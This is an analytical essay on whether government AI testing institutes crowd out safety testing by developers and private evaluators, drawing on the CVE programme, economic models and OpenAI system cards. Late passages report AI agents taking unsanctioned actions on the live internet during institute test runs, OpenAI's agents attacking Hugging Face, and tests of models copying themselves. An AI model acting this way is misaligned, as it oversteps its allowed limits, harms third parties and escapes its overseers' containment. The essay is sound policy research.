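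Almost everyone in computer security used CVE numbers, and scanners and other security tools read CVE data automatically. In a letter to the programme's board, quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, MITRE predicted damage to national vulnerability databases, tool vendors, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". The US cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted eleven months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA later said the problem had been contract administration, not money, and noted that the service had never stopped.

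CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* describes rival organisations setting up to replace the CVE system despite the extension. One was the CVE Foundation, whose founders included members of the programme's board. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* says they had worried about the world's reliance on a single funder. daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* adds that private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers and that the EU launched its own database. The scare doesn't fully explain the EU's database, because a 2022 directive had already called for one.

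This is close to a natural experiment on perceived reliability, because the service worked as well on 16 April as on 14 April, but people had become less confident that it would continue. Other organisations responded within days, which suggests that some had held back because they took the programme for granted. But setting up a foundation costs little, and nobody seems to have measured how much these organisations went on to spend.

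The lack of a rival before 2025 is weaker evidence of crowding out. A numbering system is useful because everybody uses the same one, so a second catalogue with its own numbers would have caused confusion. Users did lack a reserve, such as a spare organisation that could have taken over the existing numbers. A reserve would have been fairly cheap and, in hindsight, worth having.

The CVE programme still depended on CISA after the funding scare. In January 2026 its board heard that there would be no funding gap that March, although ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* notes that even the board had not seen the new contract. One blogger, in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying for the CVE*, believed that the CVE Foundation had enough pledges to pay MITRE a good deal more, but CISA remained in charge. In June, DiMolfetta's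 (2026) *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* reported a plan to write the agency's role into law. Secure funding protects the users but gives them less reason to pay for a reserve.

By then the main worry was the quality of the CVE programme's records. AI tools were helping researchers find flaws faster, and the programme had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). CISA published a plan to improve the records, but Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures outsiders needed to judge its progress. A security researcher told IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that plenty of businesses still treated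 the data as one reliable source of truth, which had stopped being safe "a while ago". Many people who had come to doubt the programme's funding after the scare apparently still trusted its records.

AI testing is similarly exposed to one government's budget and politics, as the upheaval at the American centre showed. It would probably be harder to replace than the CVE programme, because few organisations could match an institute's access or classified knowledge, whereas many organisations outside MITRE already assign CVE numbers and had the skills to carry on. An institute's tests could also get worse for years before anyone outside noticed, while CVE users would have noticed within days if new numbers had stopped appearing.

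## What do economic models of AI developers predict?

AI developers sell their models to other firms, which do their own safety work, and the leading developers race one another. The cases of nurses and vulnerability catalogues are poor guides to these two features of the industry. Economists and computer scientists have built economic models with these features, and five of them bear on whether one party's safety work reduces another's. None of the five includes a government testing institute, so applying their results to institutes requires a further inference.

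### Safety work along a supply chain

A hospital may buy an AI screening tool from a specialist firm that adapted a large developer's general-purpose model. Both companies can make the tool safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two such companies and a regulator. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. After that, the developer decides how safe to make its model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

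Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, which two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

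Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 it would have reached without the rule. The developer can respond by spending nothing on safety, and the specialist then has to supply all 0.49 itself or give up the product. Supplying it costs about 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so the specialist stays in business with almost no profit. The developer still earns 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

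The developer can gain this way only because the rule forces the specialist to make up the difference. Before the rule, if the developer had done nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but a weaker rule can lower safety further. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would remove almost a quarter of the product's safety. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer does better by acting as it did without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum lowers safety however the companies split the revenue, provided each gets a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer's share is larger.

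A minimum at or above 0.50 cannot lower safety, as long as both companies stay in the market. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would double safety, but the developer would contribute only enough to keep the specialist from quitting and would take all the profit. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, up from 0.1875. They could not get this result by promising to add 0.5 each, because the specialist moves last and would gain by going back to adding 0.25. A binding rule prevents that, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

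The economic model has no dominant safety provider, but an institute that promised to bring every AI model up to a fixed standard would be in a position like the specialist's, and a developer could leave the work to it. An institute that offered a fixed amount of help would not have this effect in the economic model. Revenue there rises with safety at a constant rate, so what each unregulated company adds does not depend on what the other has done. This assumption excludes ordinary crowding out.

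*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and the agencies then compete for customers.

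More training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. Each agency therefore has a target level of protection, K, and adds only what the provider has left undone. If the provider trains on n examples, the agency adds

max(0, K − n^ρ),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the provider's data suit the agency's business. Suppose K is 30 and ρ is one half. The provider's 400 examples are then worth 20 of the agency's own, and the agency adds 10. If the provider increases its examples to 900, the agency stops adding any. At 1,600, the agency has protection worth 40, more than it would have paid for itself.

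As in the additive case of the basic contribution model, crowding out is thus complete until the agencies have nothing left to cut, but total protection never falls. Crowding out can also save a lot of work, because the provider's 400 examples replace 20 at each agency, or 1,000 across 50 agencies.

The result implies that while the agencies are still doing some training, a modest public subsidy to the provider only replaces their work, whereas a subsidy to the agencies raises their targets. Once the agencies have stopped, a modest subsidy does more good if it goes to the provider.

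Competition between the agencies generally raises their safety investment above the level that maximises the industry's profits. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. If doubling the training data halves the accidents, and the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that each of five agencies aims about 53% higher than would be best for their joint profits. With two agencies, the figure is 15%.

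However, more competitors do not necessarily mean more safety. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 17%, because each has fewer sales and thinner margins to protect. The main comparisons also leave out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so an investment larger than the industry would like may still be too small for the public. The provider may invest too little even for the industry, because it pays for all of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit in fees.

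A minimum standard for the agencies does not backfire in this model. Tsoy says the result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because their model treats costs more simply and does not directly represent competition and bargaining. The order of bargaining and safety work probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the general-purpose developer agrees its share of the revenue before doing any safety work, so it can cut back without losing any of it. The travel agencies' provider bargains after doing its safety work, and an agency left with more to do would insist on a lower fee. If this explanation is right, a weak rule is most likely to backfire where long contracts fix the developer's share in advance.

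Tsoy's model comes closest of the five to including a dominant safety provider. The provider is paid, but the agencies would presumably cut back in the same way if a free public service improved the chatbot as much. This comparison applies only to everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, because the model excludes catastrophic risks.

### Does more safety mean faster development?

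Developers can also respond to safety work by changing how fast they build more capable models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain.

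Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn. But a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the danger, and it may lose the prize. A racing developer therefore accepts another month's delay only if the delay would add 33 times as much safety as would be needed to justify it under a common rule for all three developers. In the baseline, the developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

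The table shows what happens when every developer has to spend more on safety. The last column, calculated from Gan's equations, gives the risk if the developers had kept research at 50%.

| Safety share | Research share chosen | Risk of catastrophe | Risk with research held at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46% |

Extra safety research leaves less danger for a delay to remove, so the developers gain less from waiting another month. They speed up until another month of waiting is worth as much to them as before. At a 25% safety share, this undoes about a quarter of the improvement.

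Developers in the model would go even faster if they could, but they already use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for research, which leaves none for customers. This does not lower their payoff, because the payoff excludes income from customers. Real developers need that income to pay for their computers, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.

An institute seems more likely to make safety research more productive, for instance with free testing software, than to dictate how much of it companies do. If each month of safety research taught developers 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But developers would race faster, raising research to 61% of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66%. At the higher productivity levels Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so safety still improves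 overall.

Of the five productivity levels for safety research in Gan's table, the baseline has the slowest race, so developers race faster whether safety research becomes more or less productive. When it is a quarter less productive, waiting teaches them too little to be worth the delay, so they speed up to 95% research and the risk reaches 89%. The model therefore does not support a general rule that safer developers race faster.

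All these figures come from illustrative calibrations. The 75% risk is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share and sets the importance of arriving early so that racing developers choose that share. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Gan's game also fixes each developer's safety share. No developer can respond to others' safety work by cutting its own, so the model cannot show crowding out of safety investment. It describes a different way for developers to offset somebody else's safety work. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, and concludes that its audits could lower risk but would not slow the race.

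Faster safety progress has a more encouraging effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

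Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with safety knowledge advance only as fast as that knowledge does. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low. Either pattern can be stable when the risk is intermediate, and only pacing can be when it is high.

The two cutoffs depend on the speed of safety progress, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. When the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safe level, the cutoffs are (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the risk is 0.4 per unit of time.

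| Speed of safety progress | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Stable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress reduces the growth a firm gives up by keeping to the safe speed, but it does not guarantee that firms will keep to it. If the risk rises in proportion to how far firms get ahead of safety knowledge, and rises slowly enough, racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

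The two models differ mainly in what safety work does. In Gan's, it makes every speed of development less dangerous, so developers have less to gain from slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the speed at which firms can develop without danger. Firms that keep to that speed also develop faster when safety knowledge grows faster, but they take no extra risk. Real safety work probably does some of both. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can also watch and respond to each other, so one firm's restraint can sustain the other's, whereas Gan's developers each choose a single research share for the whole period.

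A government institute could be one source of the outside safety progress. The firms cannot add to that progress, so the model includes no private safety work that an institute could crowd out. In an extension of the model, firms keep their newest AI models hidden until they deploy them, so a firm that breaks its restraint can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. An institute that tests unreleased AI models could shorten that delay by telling rivals what it has seen, though developers might then refuse it access.

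### Helping one developer

A government might also support a single developer that it trusts to be careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines which developers to support. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster harms everyone. An outside party can make computing power cheaper for one developer or for all of them.

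Cheaper computing power for every developer makes a disaster less likely only if safety gets harder more slowly than performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and identical developers double both kinds of spending. If every 1% gain in performance makes safety 2% worse, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. If it makes safety only 0.5% worse, the odds rise by 19%.

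A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, since the developer may spend much of it on performance. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This second result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake might keep investing in it.

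Subsidizing the more safety-conscious of two AI developers can reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy to the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve reliably improves safety only when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the difference between the developers is smaller, the subsidy often reduces safety. Subsidizing a developer that thinks a disaster would be more harmful can also reduce safety, because its rival may put less effort into safety to keep up. The researchers checked these results by computer over a range of values but did not prove them in general.

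A heavily subsidised leader is dominant, but its safety work protects only its own system. In one version of the model, the world avoids disaster only if every developer does, much like a weakest-link good. If a developer raises its own chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises by 5 percentage points when its rival's chance is 50%, and by 9 points when its rival's is 90%. A careful leader could therefore give others more reason to be careful. But the pressure to keep up pushes them to be less careful, and the simulations show that this effect can be stronger.

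### What the models share and what they leave out

The table compares how developers respond in each model when another party does more for safety or gets help to do so.

| Model | What developers choose | Response | Dominant safety provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety level | Cut back if another company must meet a weak minimum | Added by inference |
| Tsoy | Amount of safety training | Cut back fully, but total protection never falls | Closest match, a commercial provider |
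| Gan | Speed, with safety fixed | Race faster when safety improves from the baseline | Added by inference |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, with safety progress fixed | Find restraint easier to sustain | Added by inference |
| Jensen and colleagues | Safety and performance | May cut corners when a rival gets modest help | Added by inference |

In all five models, companies care about safety only as far as it protects their own payoffs. Measures that bind or benefit only one party also tend to achieve less than expected. In Gan's model of three developers, when one slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry's risk falls by 27% of the amount it would under a common rule.

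Competition leads the travel agencies in one model to do more safety work than their industry would choose, but it leads the developers in Gan's model to race. Two developers spend 11% of their computing power on research, three spend 50% and four spend 95%. The agencies pay for their own chatbots' mistakes, whereas a catastrophe harms every developer, whoever caused it. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to sustain work on everyday errors better than work on catastrophic risks, the area where government institutes come closest to being dominant.

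None of the five models includes third-party evaluators, academics or charitable funders that could cut their own safety work. In these models, a company that has stopped its safety work also never has to find and train a new team before restarting it.

The models' most important omission is what other parties believe about a public tester's reliability. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can disagree about how hard safety is, but there is no tester. Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to be unsure about each other's hidden models but assume they know how far safety knowledge has advanced. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that agencies know how much the provider has done.

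Tsoy's result that total protection never falls depends on that knowledge. If the agency with a target of 30 believes the provider's work is worth 20, it adds 10. If the work is actually worth only 5, the agency then ends up with 15, half of what it would have had with no provider. Similarly, if an institute overstated how much safety researchers knew, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could keep to the pace it announced and still run the risk they thought they had avoided.

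## Have developers and independent evaluators done less since governments began testing?

The economic models give different predictions of how developers respond when somebody else does safety work, so it matters what developers have done. Government institutes have tested AI models since late 2023, long enough for a response to show, but nobody seems to have published a study measuring it. The evidence is mainly developers' system cards, a few agreements and a market survey. It contains no clear sign that developers or private evaluators have cut their testing overall, but it can't show whether they would have done more without the institutes.

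### What would count as evidence

A good study would record a company's spending or staff before and after a government institute gained access to its models, and would compare the kinds of testing the institute does with the kinds it doesn't. Suppose a company had ten people testing for biological and cyber risks, which the institute also tests for, and ten testing for bias, which it doesn't. Two years after the institute gains access, the first team has twelve people and the second has sixteen. If the teams would otherwise have grown equally, the difference of four people is an estimate of how much the institute's testing crowded out the company's own.

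That estimate can easily be wrong. Perhaps both teams would have grown to fourteen, but the company moved two people to bias testing because the institute was already testing for biological and cyber risks. The teams would then have twelve and sixteen people, a gap of four, even though total safety staff did not change. The estimate can also be too low. Governments chose to test for biological and cyber risks because they thought those dangers were growing, and companies would probably have expanded their own testing there anyway. That expansion would hide crowding out, just as a disaster can hide it by attracting both grants and donations to the Red Cross.

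OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. A researcher could check whether testing at the first two companies changed in 2025 relative to the other three. But the British institute also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so xAI may be the only company that can serve as a control, and a single company would make the comparison weak.

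### What the agreements give each side

Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute and the two developers would also do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. NIST said the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers, working closely with its British counterpart. The May 2026 agreements focus more narrowly on national security. According to CAISI, they allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

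A company can't rerun a classified government test and may not learn what the questions were. Classified testing is therefore a poorer replacement for the company's own, because the company doesn't know which of its tests have become redundant. A cautious company would keep all of them, but a less cautious one might assume that experts with security clearances had covered everything that mattered.

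Neither announcement mentions a promise by the developers to maintain their own testing. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the newer agreements, and OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 show that government testing can lead to such improvements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers have also credited outside reviews with strengthening their internal evaluations.

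This is the most direct testimony for crowding in, but developers have good reason to be polite about a government tester, and a better internal process may not cost more. The same paper describes pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early so it ships on time. An institute's involvement could help these teams, because managers won't want outsiders to find what their own staff missed, but it could also give managers an argument for skipping a test.

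### Two system cards from the same company

System cards are the best public record of which tests a developer ran. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026 and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, for a much stronger model, in September. The table, drawn from both cards, shows how many tests of dangerous capabilities OpenAI ran itself and which outside testers the cards list.

| Type of risk | GPT-5.5: OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.5: outside testers | Astra: OpenAI's tests | Astra: outside testers |
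|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 7 | SecureBio, CAISI | 8 | SecureBio |
| Cyber | 4 | Irregular, CAISI, British institute | 6 | Irregular |
| AI self-improvement | 4 | None | 5 | None |

SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Irregular is a private security lab. The self-improvement tests measure how well a model can do AI research. The biology count for Astra leaves out two tests that OpenAI was retiring, and the cyber count leaves out long attacks on real software that its experts supervised.

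In the two areas that governments test most, OpenAI went from 11 tests to 14 (up 27%). In self-improvement, it went from four to five (up 25%). This small version of the comparison described above shows almost no difference, but the numbers are so low that one more self-improvement test would have raised the 25% to 50%. Governments also give self-improvement some attention. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) mentions British findings on whether models can copy themselves, a closely related question.

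A bigger weakness is that OpenAI had been working with the American institute for well over a year before either card appeared. The comparison can show whether OpenAI cut back as government testing continued, but not what happened when that testing began.

The capability sections for Astra don't mention CAISI, but governments may still have been testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported the British institute's tests of cyber safeguards in a separate section of the GPT-5.5 card, and some government results are presumably too sensitive to publish.

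OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-5.5 instead of relying only on the government's. After seven biology tests of its own, it reported that CAISI's experts had found no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities compared with an earlier model that had its refusals removed. In cyber, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 had not reached "Critical", the top level in its risk policy, because the model had failed to produce a working attack of the most serious kind in OpenAI's own tests on widely used, well-protected software.

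In April, both OpenAI and CAISI tested GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of text. By September OpenAI had dropped its version. OpenAI said its models now did so well on the puzzles that the scores were no longer informative. That explanation is more believable than CAISI having crowded the test out, since OpenAI replaced the puzzles with harder tests.

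OpenAI's cyber range test has also disappeared, which is harder to explain. The test requires a model to break into a simulated network, and in April GPT-5.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios. The test is not among the six automated tests of Astra or the cyber tests that OpenAI listed as retired. The British institute also runs cyber ranges, so the omission is consistent with crowding out. But GPT-5.5 left only one scenario unsolved, so there was little reason to repeat the test on a stronger model.

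Anthropic may have divided the work in a similar way. It reported five of its own cyber tests for Claude Opus 5, two of them new, alongside cyber range testing by the British institute. Anthropic doesn't describe any of its five tests as a range, although one covers long attacks with many steps. If Anthropic once ran its own range and stopped because the institute had a better one, that would be a sensible form of crowding out, but the card for one model can't show whether this happened.

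### Why counting tests is not enough

The number of tests is a poor measure of the effort they took. One of OpenAI's biology tests is a quiz with 60 multiple-choice questions. In one of the supervised assessments that the table leaves out, Astra spent 29 hours attacking a web browser and another 12 adapting its attack to the official release, while experts watched.

OpenAI gives an unusually concrete figure for its safety effort. It estimates that part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000. The total would be higher because the figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. If developers published such figures for every model and type of risk, researchers could begin to see where safety spending was rising or falling.

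The number of tests can also rise while spending stays flat, because a company that runs a public benchmark doesn't have to design the questions. Four of OpenAI's six automated cyber tests of Astra were public benchmarks, and Anthropic used two of those four.

The outside testers' work also seems to have grown between the two cards. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI had switched off its content filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused so often on one set of tasks that the results were hard to interpret. CAISI got a version that refused less. By September, SecureBio also had a version of Astra trained to help with everything. Irregular went from two sets of challenges to three, and the new set had 226 challenges.

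SecureBio repeated some of OpenAI's testing of Astra and also tested something new. OpenAI's biology tests use 322 virology questions that SecureBio wrote, and SecureBio also ran its own virology test on Astra. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8%, and SecureBio, which leaves out questions the model refuses to answer, reported 57.8%. The similar scores are reassuring because readers no longer have to rely on OpenAI's word. SecureBio also tested whether Astra could rebuild biological AI models from published papers, which OpenAI's own biology tests do not cover. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for OpenAI's previous model.

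In these two cards, biology and cyber each had a private evaluator working alongside the government in April, and both evaluators were still there in September with better access. If government testing were driving private evaluators out of business, it should happen first in those areas. This evidence covers only one developer and two evaluators, and both evaluators may have lost other clients.

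### What happened where governments test little

Bias and environmental impact are better examples of subjects that government institutes mostly do not evaluate. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models. Each report was scored from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven social topics. The table gives yearly averages for three of them, calculated from the study's quarterly figures and weighted by number of models.

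| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Developers reported less about bias and the environment while governments built up their testing of other risks. Some of the change comes from new developers entering the data, since the study covers 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest.

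These figures, used as a comparison group, don't show that government testing crowds in safety work. Testing rose where governments were active and fell where they weren't, but most of the fall in environmental reporting came before any government institute existed. The average for the first nine months of 2023, before the British institute opened, was already down to 0.63.

Companies may have moved staff from bias to biology because ministers were asking about biology, in which case the institutes would have increased one kind of safety work at the expense of another. But developers the researchers interviewed in September 2025 gave other reasons. One said the political climate had led the company to play down bias, and another said the environment had become a touchy subject. The study also measures what companies published, and a company that stops publishing a test may still run it.

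Reuel and colleagues found a much sharper division of labour between developers and outside researchers. Third-party reports scored 2.64 for detail on average, against 0.77 for developers' reports. But the way the reports were collected would produce a large gap even if developers and academics took no notice of each other. Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside reports by searching for studies of these topics, while they counted a developer's release report even if it covered none of them. The gap is therefore weak evidence that developers were leaving work on bias to academics.

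### The market for independent testing

Sales figures might show whether private evaluators are struggling. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, with about 12,500 employees. They added roughly £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if it can remove the barriers to wider use of AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

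These figures cover far more than safety testing of frontier models. Assurance here means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, so it would include a consultant who checks a bank's lending software for bias or an auditor who certifies a hospital's procedures for managing AI. Companies that develop or use AI can also do assurance work themselves. According to the roadmap, independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also cites a November 2024 analysis that found 161 UK-based assurance firms. Both numbers describe roughly the same period, so the difference probably comes from what was counted, not from sudden growth.

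Growth in a market this broad is almost no evidence of whether the AI Security Institute has crowded out other testers. Even if the institute had taken every client from the three or four British firms able to test a frontier model, the national total would barely have changed.

The obstacles that assurance firms describe are more informative. The firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and auditing, and smaller firms have trouble keeping them. Clients are reluctant to share training data and other confidential information, so outside firms know too little about how developers build new systems to design good tests for them. Customers can't easily tell a good evaluator from a bad one, because no accredited body in Britain certifies evaluators' skills. According to the roadmap, the market also gives firms little incentive to invest in new methods.

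The government roadmap does not list competition from the AI Security Institute as a problem, though it was perhaps unlikely to. The institute could still be making two of the listed problems worse. Its technical staff of just over 100 is less than 1% of the 12,500 people in the assurance workforce, which suggests that it does little harm to the market as a whole. But it recruits from the small fraction of that workforce who could test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons. It could also make access harder for private firms, because a developer that has already given a government body its unreleased model may see less reason to take the risk again.

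An older assessment, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), is more favourable and credits the institutes with a pivotal role in growing and strengthening the field of safety evaluations. That is plausible for 2023 and 2024, when there was little private testing to displace, but it isn't evidence of how the institutes affect a mature field.

Some evaluators have since moved into work that governments mostly don't do. Most outside testing has meant querying a finished model remotely. In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, documents and staff as its employees have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for more of these assessments, because testing a model from outside reveals little about how its developer uses it internally. The early ones were short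 and narrow, and involved only a few people.

An evaluator that can't match the government's classified knowledge might well specialise in something else, and this could be a useful kind of crowding out. But METR may equally have chosen this work because it was worried about what developers do with models before release. Its staff could say which reason mattered, although an evaluator that depends on developers for access and on governments for goodwill might not be frank in public.

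### When government testers lose standing

In the worked examples with three companies, others did more testing when their trust in the provider fell. Several events in the last two years could have reduced trust in both main institutes, so we can check whether others did more testing afterward.

The British institute changed its mission twice in its first 15 months, and in February 2025 it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, this removed the concerns of civil society groups from its scope. Bias is one such concern. If developers had been leaving bias to the institute, they should have returned to it after the change, but apparently they did not. Their average score for reporting on bias from April to September 2025 was 0.58, the same as in 2024. The most likely reason is that few developers had ever relied on the institute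 for this, and American politics was pushing them to do less about bias at the time.

The same paper describes a weakening international network. The United States withdrew from commitments to test models jointly with other countries, so any institute that had counted on American results had to do more testing itself or go without those results. Knowing which they did would be good evidence on whether public institutes crowd each other out, but finding out would require their test plans from before and after the withdrawal.

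Upheavals at the American centre began in early 2025, when observers expected the new administration to shift the centre's focus from AI safety to speeding up AI development. In May 2026, Axios reported that the centre had continued testing and had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Developers also kept working with it, and three signed agreements that month despite the turmoil over its leadership.

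Signing an agreement is weak evidence that a developer trusts the centre's tests, however. The press had reported a day earlier that the administration was considering requiring government clearance before companies could release new models. A developer that thought the tests were worthless could still have signed in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Its decision about its own testing would be better evidence of what it believed.

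OpenAI's two cards span the summer when members of Congress questioned the centre's silence about its research. OpenAI ran more tests at the end of this period than at the start, which would be expected if it trusted the centre less. But it would probably have run more tests of Astra anyway, because Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability.

In July 2026, AI agents in some of the British institute's test runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The institute had failed to contain a model, which doesn't necessarily mean that it is bad at finding flaws. A developer might still trust the institute's findings but hesitate to give it a model without safeguards. Worse access would make the institute's tests less reliable, and other companies might not realise this for some time.

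The effect of the July runs on other parties' testing will be hard to isolate because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month. OpenAI says it responded with stricter isolation and constant monitoring of its most capable models. Other developers that tightened their controls that summer could have been reacting to either event or both.

### Other reasons for testing more

The most obvious explanation for the growth in testing is that models have become more dangerous, and OpenAI's cards fit it reasonably well. Cyber testing grew most between the cards, from four automated tests to six, and Astra's cyber abilities also improved greatly. It solved 86 of Irregular's 226 new challenges, while the previous model solved 34. Biology had a net increase of only one test, and Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor at predicting how well modified viruses would form. Self-improvement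 tests also increased, although the cards list no government as a tester in that area.

European law could also explain some of it. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, between the two cards, and a company that must show regulators its evaluations has reason to run more of them regardless of what an institute does. Studying developers that don't sell in Europe could separate this effect from that of the institutes, but there are no large ones.

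Companies also have commercial reasons to design tests themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a developer facing compulsory evaluations may prefer to do the research behind them, to shape the tests in its own favour. This would lead developers to do more when a government begins testing, but the extra work might not improve safety. Private evaluators have a similar incentive to make their tests easier, because developers may prefer to hire the one with the easiest test. The paper therefore suggests that governments and philanthropists should consider funding work on evaluations regardless of how much companies already spend.

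Safety tests can also be useful for building products. Testers often have to make a model better at a task to find out how dangerous it could be. Some of OpenAI's self-improvement tests ask whether a model can fix bugs in the company's own experiments or write faster code for its own chips, which the company would want to know even if it had no interest in safety. The growth in the number of OpenAI's tests may therefore overstate the growth in its safety investment.

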